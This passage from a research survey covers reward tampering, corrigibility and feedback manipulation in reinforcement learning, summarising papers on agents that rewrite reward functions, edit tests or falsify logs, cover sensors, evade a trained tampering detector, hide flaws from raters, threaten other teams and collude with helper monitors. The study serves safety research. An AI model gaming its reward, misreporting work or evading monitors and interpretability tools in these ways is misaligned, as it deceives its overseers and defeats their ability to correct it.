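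*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds the same tendency in a model of an agent that builds petrol or electric cars. The agent avoids creating a successor whose reward function would lead to materially different actions. A change in the reward for electric cars has no effect on its choice if it would build petrol cars anyway. The agent also has an incentive, which designers may welcome, to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function.

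A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and use them to pursue its present objective, even though it will actually pursue whatever objective it has by then. The diagram of its plan contains only one player, and no path leads from Θ₂ to the rewards it is maximising. It therefore has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or to protect it.

In the grid, the TI-ignoring agent's reward function also favours rocks at first. The agent expects to collect both rocks whichever route it takes, so it chooses the shorter one, which crosses the user's tile. After the crossing, its current reward function favours diamonds, so it makes a new plan and collects the diamond. This success depends partly on the layout, because the agent has no reason to avoid the user or to look for them. If the shortest route to the rocks had bypassed the user's tile, the agent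 would have gathered rocks.

An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), expresses the same distinction as two interventions on the agent's policy. An agent that considers changes evaluates do(πₜ = π), which sets its policy to π now and lets later events alter it. An agent that ignores them evaluates do(πₜ:∞ = π), which sets the policy to π now and at every later step.

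The choice between the two versions depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about the agent resisting their corrections. TI-ignoring agents can also be simpler to program because they don't have to predict future reward functions, whereas a TI-considering agent has to work backwards from the last step to find out what each later self would do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that existing algorithms may already behave like one version or the other, with Q-learning closer to ignoring changes and some variants of SARSA closer to considering them.

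### Three assumptions

The result for TI-considering agents assumes that the implemented reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. The result for TI-ignoring agents assumes only that it is private and state-based.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The privacy assumption fails if others can inspect the function and respond to it. A robot might then rewrite its reward function to convince another robot that it will cooperate, and it could gain from this even as judged by its original reward function.

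A reward function is uninformative if observing it tells the agent nothing about how the state will change. Suppose a user knows which of two tunnels is about to flood and would correct the reward function differently in each case. A TI-considering robot might alter its reward function so that the user's correction reveals which tunnel will flood. A TI-ignoring robot has no such reason to alter it, because it plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.

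A state-based reward function scores each future state without regard to the reward parameters in force at that time. Designers could easily violate this condition by accident. Suppose the current function rewards the agent for following tomorrow's instructions. Those instructions are part of tomorrow's reward parameters, so the agent can gain by making them easy to follow. Judging the future by the current function doesn't remove this gain, because the current function depends on a later one.

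Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often hold only partly. They argue that stating the assumptions at least lets designers judge, in each case, how far the assumptions fail and what would follow.

### Learning the intended reward

Current-RF agents either resist corrections or fail to anticipate them. An alternative is to make the agent pursue Θ* itself and treat what the user says or does as evidence about Θ*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this direct learning. One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows.

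A direct learner starts with a probability for each possible intended reward function and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It cannot change Θ*, because no arrow leads there from its actions. It can change the user's data, but the data affect rewards only through the agent's later actions, so they matter to it only as information. If the data also meet versions of the three assumptions above, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for them is to make them more informative about Θ*.

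Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds, with rocks worth −1, or rocks, with diamonds worth −1. If it collects either kind without asking, its expected intended reward is 0. If it asks first, it can collect whichever the user wants, one diamond or two rocks, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 per step. If it forces the user to answer "rocks", the answer carries no information and the expected reward is 0 again. A standard agent whose reward function followed the user's answer would force that answer, because two rocks would then earn more than one diamond.

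In this example, the agent's expected belief after any action is still that diamonds and rocks are equally likely. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent cannot change the process's expected result, as is the case here.

Direct learning depends heavily on the starting probabilities and on the likelihood, which specifies how probable each piece of data is under each intended reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot check the likelihood against experience, and the designers must specify it correctly. Suppose they tell the agent that the user's answers are always reliable, but a faulty terminal displays "rocks" whatever the user types. The agent will gather rocks with complete confidence. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would adopt it.

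A counterfactual agent does not need a hand-specified likelihood. It maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed policy that the designers consider safe. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the parameters can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Stepping on a parameter tile changes the actual reward function but not the hypothetical one, so the agent gains nothing by doing it.

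The diagram contains two copies of most nodes, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent's actions affect only the actual states, while the reward parameters come from the hypothetical copy. To predict these parameters, the agent must be able to learn how people update the reward function, and that process must work the same way in both copies.

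Such an agent may ignore a correction that its own behaviour provoked. For example, a user might forbid a route only after seeing the agent break a vase on it. The agent may disregard this ban because the user would not have issued it if the agent had followed a safe policy of standing still.

The table compares the five agents once they have placed their objects, again assuming the goal area has room for all three. "Own reward" is the reward per step under the function the agent ends up maximising.

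| Agent | Objects collected | Own reward | Intended reward | Possible instrumental goal for its reward function or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 | Change the function to raise reward |
| TI-considering | Both rocks | 2 | −2 | Preserve the function |
| TI-ignoring | Diamond | 1 | 1 | None |
| Direct learner | Diamond | 1 | 1 | Make the user's data more informative |
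| Counterfactual | Diamond | 1 | 1 | Make the actual function more informative about the hypothetical one |

A direct learner's goal of obtaining information is usually desirable, since it leads the agent to visit the user as soon as possible. It could also lead an agent to interrogate someone by force. But agents that learn the intended reward can also plan for several possible objectives at once, which may make them more careful about side effects.

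Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to its own learning process when it plans. Such an agent would have no reason to stop its users from replacing that process, so if the learning went wrong, they could turn the learning off and freeze the current reward function.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

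These claims concern ideal agents that already know how to plan. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging changes by current values to agents that learn by trial and error. Many such agents store their experiences in a buffer and train on random samples from it. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. Their method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values, and the agent decides whether to learn from it.

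The agent first makes two copies of its current networks. It trains one on the buffer plus the new experience and the other on the buffer alone, for the same number of steps. It then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores each run of n steps as

Σ γᵗ · R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ · Q̂(sₙ, aₙ), summed over t = 0 to n − 1.

Here R̂ is the agent's current model of the reward, Q̂ is its current estimate of the value of everything after the run, and γ discounts later rewards. If the policy trained with the new experience scores at least as well as the one trained without it, the agent adds the experience to the buffer. Otherwise the agent discards it and starts a new episode. To save time, the agent runs this test only when the reward it received differs noticeably from the one R̂ predicted.

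The agent needs some initial experience without reward hacking, or its current values would offer no protection. Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in versions of their four gridworlds with the exploit removed. For three simulated robots, random actions were enough because they rarely trigger the exploit.

The Box Moving environment shows how the test works. The agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives it a reward of 5 for behaviour that moves the box down. A copy of the agent trained on this experience learns to use the cell repeatedly. The current reward model has not learned to predict the bonus, so it gives the resulting policy a low score, and the agent rejects the experience. In a control version where the bonus does not interfere with moving the box up, the agent accepted every experience and learned the best policy.

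Opryshko and colleagues tested their method in seven environments, running each ten times. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the faulty rewards in all seven, while the new method performed about as well as an "oracle" trained on the intended reward. On the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after the initial data did much worse than the protected agents, so those agents had learned something useful after that point.

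They also tested a simpler method that froze the reward model after the initial training and then accepted every experience. The table's final column shows whether this method also matched the oracle on average.

| Environment | Exploit | Frozen reward model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5 for moving the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut has no cost when the supervisor is away | No |
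| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No fair comparison |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10 | Yes |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding still in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 | Yes |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | A sensor fault rewards hard contact at speed | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | A sensor fault rewards running with the front low | Yes |

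The accept-or-reject test therefore made a clear difference in only one environment, Absent Supervisor. In the others where a comparison was possible, learning a reward model early and keeping it was enough. That is close to the original current-reward idea, but it works only if the early model is accurate. In one run of the Ant task, the agent with the frozen model exploited its errors, and the agent's true performance collapsed.

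The method increases training time by a factor of 1.8 for the robot arm and 4.2 for HalfCheetah. It also depends on predicting where each policy would lead. Opryshko and colleagues used the true environment for these predictions in most experiments, although a learned model worked in Box Moving. In Tomato Watering, the method succeeded only because they gave the agent a world model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. When they changed Absent Supervisor to show ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, the agent detected hacking less consistently.

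Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where the agent's score for any relevant policy is within ε of that policy's true intended return. The agent then rejects every experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. If R̂ is wrong by at most ε(R) in any state and Q̂ by at most ε(Q), and the predictions of the world are exact, then

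ε ≤ ε(R) · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + ε(Q) · γⁿ.

In most of the gridworld experiments, γ was 0.95 and n was 30. With these values, a reward-model error of 0.05 would limit the guarantee to losses of more than about 1.6, even if Q̂ were perfect. This would be useful protection, since the largest possible return was 20. But an error of 0.5 would limit the guarantee to losses of more than 15.7. The relevant error is the reward model's largest gap from the intended reward in any state, including states missing from the initial data. Opryshko and colleagues expect the method to do better than the bound in practice, because errors that affect both policies tend to cancel out. The guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could still add up.

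They compared their approach with the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for departing from a base policy. In each gridworld, they looked for a penalty strength that would rank the oracle's policy above both the initial safe policy and a hacking policy. They found none in any of the ten runs for Rocks and Diamonds. For Absent Supervisor, such a strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they derived the policies and measured the departure. They compared only finished policies and did not train any with the penalty.

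In this study's version of the Rocks and Diamonds environment, unlike the one that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used, the reward function is correct until the agent presses the switch. The environment therefore tests whether an agent will protect a good objective, but not whether it will accept a correction to a bad one. By design, the method rejects experiences that would lead to behaviour that conflicts with the agent's current values. If a user corrected a wrong reward function, the method could reject the new rewards just as it would reject a hack. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

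### A protected reward function can still be wrong

An agent with no reason to change its reward function may still game it if the function is badly specified, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open how to specify a good one. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race in CoastRunners as an example of this gaming. If the reward model has already learned to value the targets that the boat hits as it circles, their test would not reject a policy of circling forever.

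The coding agent from earlier shows the same limit. Suppose it has a third option: leave the program broken and edit the tests so that they always pass. A standard agent evaluates each option using the tests as they will be afterwards, while a current-RF agent uses the current tests.

| Action | Pass rate on the tests in force afterwards | Pass rate on the current tests | Chance of a working program |
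|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Special-case the tests | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Edit the tests | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard agent edits the tests. The current-RF agent leaves the tests alone but writes code that handles the test cases specially, so the user still gets a broken program. A direct learner could treat the tests as evidence of a broader goal and repair the program. But its designers would first have to specify how likely they would be to write those tests under each possible goal, and they could get that wrong too.

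## What if the agent can falsify the information on which its reward is based?

A coding agent that does not change its tests or reward function may still control the function's input. Suppose the function reads a log file and gives a reward of 1 if every test is marked as passed. The agent can leave the program broken, skip the tests and write that log itself. Current-reward optimisation removes the gain from rewriting the reward function, but it does not help here because the existing function already gives a reward of 1 for the false log.

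Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward function (RF)-input tampering. Designers assume some relationship between the reward function's inputs and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers with the inputs if it changes this relationship beyond the range the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In the extreme case, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011, an agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and controls everything its reward function receives.

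The definition refers to task-relevant features because using the full state of the world would give the wrong answer when, for example, a cleaning robot tapes a picture of a clean floor over its lens. The camera still works as before and shows whatever is in front of it, but the relationship between the image and the dirt on the floor has changed. Turning the camera also changes that relationship, but the designers expect that.

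Designers can run a reward function on any input they like and check the output. They cannot test how the inputs depend on the world in the same way, because they would have to put the world itself into each state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special case of gaming, since the reward function is intact but rewards the wrong thing. In ordinary gaming the inputs remain accurate, as in CoastRunners, where the boat did hit the targets that the game counted.

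### A diagram with an alterable view

In the diagram for this problem, the agent and the reward function observe the state Sₜ only through Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼₜ describes how the task-relevant features currently appear. The agent can influence its reward by changing the world (A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂) or by changing how the world looks (A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂). Because of the second path, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on Θᴼ₂.

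Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four cells, above and to the right of it, and earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain tile, it adds a fake diamond to one of the four cells in its view. The fakes are attached to the view, so they move with the agent. An attempt to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most reward by adding four fakes and then walking to the goal area.

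The fake diamonds also block the agent's own view, which can discourage tampering. Suppose the agent reaches the goal area 90% of the time when it can see, and earns 1 for bringing a real diamond. With fakes over its lens, it would earn 2 on arrival but arrive only 30% of the time. Its expected reward is therefore 0.9 without tampering and 0.6 with it. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see where it was going, so tampering would have an expected reward of 1.8. Even with a shared camera, the disincentive disappears if the agent can remember the way.

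### Rewards based on the whole history

A reward function that receives every past observation and action can depend on which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far. So if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, this function would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and would give no reward for fake diamonds.

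Such a function has little practical use, because designers who knew the right policy could program it directly. They need a function that recognises success however the agent achieves it. In the coding example, the function could ignore any log written by the agent's commands, but the designers would have to anticipate every way of producing a false log. The condition that a reliable policy exists can also fail, because in an unpredictable environment there may be no such policy unless the observations carry some information about the task.

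History-based rewards do not prevent an agent from replacing its reward function, since the old function cannot penalise anything once a new one is in place. However, designers can combine history-based rewards with current-reward optimisation.

### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that plans ahead needs a model that predicts future observations, and many such models summarise the past in a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states or the internal activity of a neural network. An agent that has just taped a fake diamond to its lens can still predict where the real diamond is, so a reward based on that belief would not increase.

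The reward function must match the way the predictive model represents belief states. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that plans for such changes may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, which could interfere with further training. An agent that ignores these changes when it plans has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

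Even a stable belief state can be hard to interpret. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can gain reward by entering them, which is ordinary gaming rather than input tampering. The beliefs must also represent progress on the task. Training a model only to predict observations does not encourage it to track a fact that will never affect what the agent sees. In the grid, this training does encourage the model to track the real diamonds, because the agent can remove the fakes and see the real ones again.

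Everitt, Hutter and colleagues did not test either remedy on trained agents. The Tomato Watering experiment by Opryshko and colleagues suggests one practical difficulty, which is that tampering may also distort the model that the agent's beliefs come from.

### When any reward may be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that know only that some of their rewards may be false. Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C to the usual model. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C(s, r(s)), which equals r(s) if the state is uncorrupted. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor, so that C(shower, r) = 1 whatever r is.

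This model covers both gaming and tampering because it represents the difference between true and observed reward but not its cause. It also treats the corruption function as fixed. The agent can enter a state where its observed reward is wrong, but Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues leave open what happens if it can change the function, for instance by building a delusion box.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) measures performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment. Its "no free lunch" theorem shows that if an agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, whatever policy it follows.

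The proof pairs each world with one in which the true reward of every state changes from r to 1 − r. A suitable corruption function can make the observed rewards the same in both. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Suppose the robot can shower or bake a cake. In one world showering is worth 1 and baking 0, and in the other the values are reversed. A robot that always showers has a worst-case regret of 1 per step. Choosing by coin toss reduces this to 0.5, and no policy can do better.

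Some restriction on the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that certain states are safe and that at most q of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common enough that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

Even then, a standard agent can do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence and maximises expected true reward. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state it believes is best. But the same observations could come from a world where that state has a true reward near zero and a state that looked worthless has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. With 100 risky states, the average regret can reach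 0.99 per step.

That result concerns the worst world in a class, so an agent whose initial beliefs were roughly right could still do well on average. But it shows that having the agent learn from the reward signal instead of maximising it is not enough if the agent cannot check the signal.

### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. A robot with a faulty shower sensor therefore never gets evidence that the sensor is wrong. In what Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

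Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent learns there. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, this must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be false. An ordinary agent, which observes only the reward of the state it is in, would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and could rule out only the possibility that both observations were wrong.

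In general, the agent can learn the true reward function if it can find out about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q states, correct reports always outnumber false ones. If the agent then uses what it has learned to maximise true reward, its average regret per step falls to zero over time.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues apply this condition to several ways of learning what people want:

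- **Human evaluation in a laboratory:** A supervisor can judge any situation while the agent is in a place known to be safe, so the condition can hold.
- **Stories:** An agent can hear a story about almost any situation from many places, so the condition can also hold.
- **Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning:** The agent watches a person act, which mostly reveals the value of states that the person could soon reach. There may be too few independent views of each state.

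The condition suits sensory faults, which depend on where the agent is, but not mistakes that are the same wherever the agent is. For example, if the supervisor misjudges the value of showering, the agent gets the same wrong answer whichever room it asks from.

### Optimising less

An agent that cannot cross-check its rewards can still choose at random from a set of good options instead of relying on the state that looks best. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilisation, in 2016. In the simplest version, the agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

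If high rewards are common and at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, setting δ to 1 − √(q/|S|) limits the average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. Choosing at random helps because an optimiser favours the states where a false reward does the most harm. In the boat race, a quantilising agent could give up about a fifth of its score and choose among many policies that finish the race.

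Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 cells. One corrupt cell had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal cells had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty cells had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value.

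| Goal cells | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92, but its true reward was almost zero. All three values of δ select the same cells, so choosing evenly among them would give a true reward of about 0.45 with one goal cell, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results are close to these figures for two and four goal cells, but far below them for one goal cell at the two higher values of δ. The results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt cell stayed there.

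The guarantee does not cover this grid, because most cells have low rewards. A more general version of the method, for environments where the agent must keep moving to earn reward, often has a much weaker guarantee. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of every policy, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

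*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. The agent collects apples but has no secure channel for receiving rewards. Instead, the simulation stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading as well. Other blocks can store the score from which the reward function calculates the reward, so an agent can falsify either the function's input or its output.

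Separating true reward from feedback makes tampering measurable. Kumar and colleagues compare the value the reward function wrote with the value the agent read, and judge the agent's performance by a true reward that it never sees. A mismatch between the two values does not show whether the agent moved a block on purpose or bumped into it, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

The blocks could stand for many real sources of feedback. In one of their examples, an AI system manages an economy and finds ways to influence surveys so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. This could happen even if the chosen economic indicators, when measured accurately, captured everything people wanted.

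### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a form of decoupled feedback. At each step, a supervisor scores an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore maximise its immediate score without planning ahead, so it has no reason to work towards a future opportunity to tamper. But it may still tamper when it can do so immediately, because the tampering action can inflate its own score.

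Decoupled approval removes this gain by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and trains only on that score. Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button with probability p, the score averages 1 + 10p when the agent asks about working and 10p when it asks about pressing, so working scores 1 higher on average for any p.

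Uesato and colleagues prove that corruption doesn't change the average training update if tampering adds the same amount to every score, but they consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Suppose the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing it. Questions about working then receive 1 and questions about pressing receive 10p, so training favours the button only when p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that decoupling may remain safe as long as the agent rarely tampers.

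In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The scores came from a neural network trained with secure access to the true reward. Agents learned either by Q-learning or by policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly.

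| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Approval alone produced most of the improvement. The approval agents mainly collected apples and tampered when their route took them close to a block. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by a half to two thirds, and the policy-gradient version matched the 6% tampering rate of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, the Q-learning version's tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

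The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering. When it assigned a high probability to tampering, it penalised the agent and ended the episode. It caught every tampering episode of a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Designers who relied on the detector alone could have concluded that they had solved the problem.

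These agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could score. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions the agent never took and accurately predict their consequences. In these experiments, a fixed network gave the scores, so the agent could falsify the record of its approval but could not change how the network scored actions.

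## Why might a system influence the people who rate it, and can it be trained not to?

The network in the decoupled approval experiments was fixed, but reading a system's work may change what a human rater believes or wants. A system that earns reward from ratings can therefore gain either by doing better work or by influencing the rater.

### Reward modelling as a diagram

In reward modelling, people give feedback on a system's behaviour, and developers train a second model to predict what those people would approve of. This reward model then supplies the system's reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent the process by adding two kinds of node to the diagram of a Markov decision process. Θᴴ stands for the person's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. Dₜ stands for the feedback at step t, such as a score or a demonstration, and depends on Θᴴ and on everything the agent has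 done so far. The reward is the model's score for the current state, given all earlier feedback:

Rₜ = M(Sₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁).

The diagram has a path from the first action through the feedback to the next reward (A₁ → D₁ → R₂), so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. No arrow leads into Θᴴ, so this version assumes the agent cannot change what the person wants.

In another post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. People have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it, and observing it may affect their mood, beliefs or preferences. Behaviour can therefore influence human judgement, which affects the feedback and then the learned reward. The effect is stronger in long interactions, but a single exchange is enough. For example, people usually read a post before deciding whether to "like" it, so a post that stirs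 their emotions can get more likes.

Suppose a language model is summarising a report that leaves an important question open. It can write a frank summary that mentions the gap or a confident one that conceals it. A rater approves of the frank summary with probability 0.6 and of the confident one with probability 0.9, but would approve of the confident one with probability only 0.3 if they knew about the gap. The model's expected reward is the probability of approval, so it does best by concealing the gap. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the rater's beliefs, because if it wrote the confident summary but the rater believed what the frank one would have told them, its expected reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.3.

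The problem changes once developers have trained the reward model and stopped collecting feedback. Nobody reads the summary before the reward model scores it, so the system can no longer raise its score by changing a rater's beliefs. But a reward model trained on these ratings will also give the confident summary a higher score. The system then learns to exploit mistakes that raters made earlier, and what it learns may mislead its users.

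Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They argue that content recommenders can meet it, because developers usually train them to influence users by any means, including appeals to bias and emotion, but they say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative. A commenter on the post objected that almost anything appeals to somebody's biases, so what counts as covert depends on social norms. The incentive test avoids this dispute, but it cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, since both change a rater's beliefs.

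### Feedback from several people

A system can also gain by influencing the feedback that trains a different system. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI assistant. The two members of a team share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. There are two types of vaccine, and team j's reward is

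θⱼN₁ + (1 − θⱼ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type and θⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the team's person puts on type one. The people say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team withholds their true preference.

The threat could benefit the threatening team if, for example, θ is 0.8 for that team and 0.2 for the other. If the threatened person answers honestly, their assistant makes 90 vaccines of type two, which are worth 18 to the threatening team. If the person doesn't answer, the assistant might consider both types equally valuable and make 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total to the threatening team. The threatened person gives in because 50 of each are also worth 50 to them, while destroyed vaccines are worth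 nothing.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli propose that assistants should assume people want similar things. In the vaccine game, this means assuming that the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 of one type beats making 50 of each only if a person's weight on that type is above 5/9, which is 1/18 more than 1/2. If the two people prefer different types, their values of θ lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so each is within 1/18 of it and both teams do best with 50 of each. The assumption also makes an honest answer from the other team's person useful evidence about the assistant's own reward, and a threat would destroy that evidence.

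In a comment on Ward's (2022) informal summary, published under the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the remedy is temporary at best. Once an assistant has learned all it can about its own reward, it no longer needs the other person's honest answer and can start to manipulate them. Ward accepted this and said he was not sure he endorsed the assumption. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time. The assumption may also be false, and the assistant might interrogate people for information, as a direct learner might.

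In this summary, a manipulation incentive is an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that lowers that player's utility. This includes open threats, which a definition based on covert influence would exclude. Ward also shows that if a manipulator can make people behave however it likes, and does not care which person ends up with which behaviour, an observer can learn nothing about their preferences from their behaviour. Real manipulators have less control, so less information would usually be lost. But some is lost even when no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer cannot rule it out.

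Raters can also manipulate the system. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to steer a model towards what they want. They show that a single such rater can move the result of existing training methods arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. They also show that any method that removes the gain from lying does, in the worst case, k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters.

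### Helpers and interpretability tools

One way to improve feedback is to give the rater another AI system that checks the work and points out errors or attempts at manipulation. Several proposals use this idea for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily judge alone. These proposals include AI safety via debate and recursive reward modelling, in which earlier AI systems help people evaluate later ones.

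Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that adding a helper who advises the rater leaves the original path in place, because the system's behaviour still affects the rater and the rater still gives the feedback. It also adds a second path, which runs from the behaviour through the helper's advice to the rater. The diagram therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on the advice, and the system may gain by misleading the helper.

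In the summary example, suppose the helper notices the concealed gap with probability h and tells the rater. The confident summary then gets approval with probability

0.9 × (1 − h) + 0.3 × h = 0.9 − 0.6h.

The frank summary still gets 0.6, so a helper removes the gain from concealment if it notices the gap more than half the time. With h = 0.8, the confident summary gets only 0.42. But if the system can find a wording that reduces h to 0.2, the confident summary gets 0.78 and is again the better choice. The arrows are the same in both cases, so whether the helper works depends on how well it detects wording the system has chosen to get past it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether weaker systems can supervise stronger ones this way.

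They also warn that the helper and the system might collude. Scalable oversight relies on the helper criticising the system as sharply as possible, but depending on the goals they acquired in training, both might gain by misleading the rater together. This could happen even if each tries to maximise only its immediate reward. For example, a helper that treats its choice as a choice of policy might realise that if its policy is to cooperate, training would produce a partner that cooperates too.

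An interpretability tool, which examines a neural network's internal workings, could let a rater respond to what a system is planning as well as to what it does. For example, the rater could withhold approval from a summary if the tool showed that the model had detected the gap. The diagram is the same as with a helper, except that the advice depends on the system's internals. Whether those internals count as a decision depends on what training can change. If they do, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the tool's interpretation, and the system could gain by making its internals harder to read.

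### Comparing the actual world with a hypothetical one

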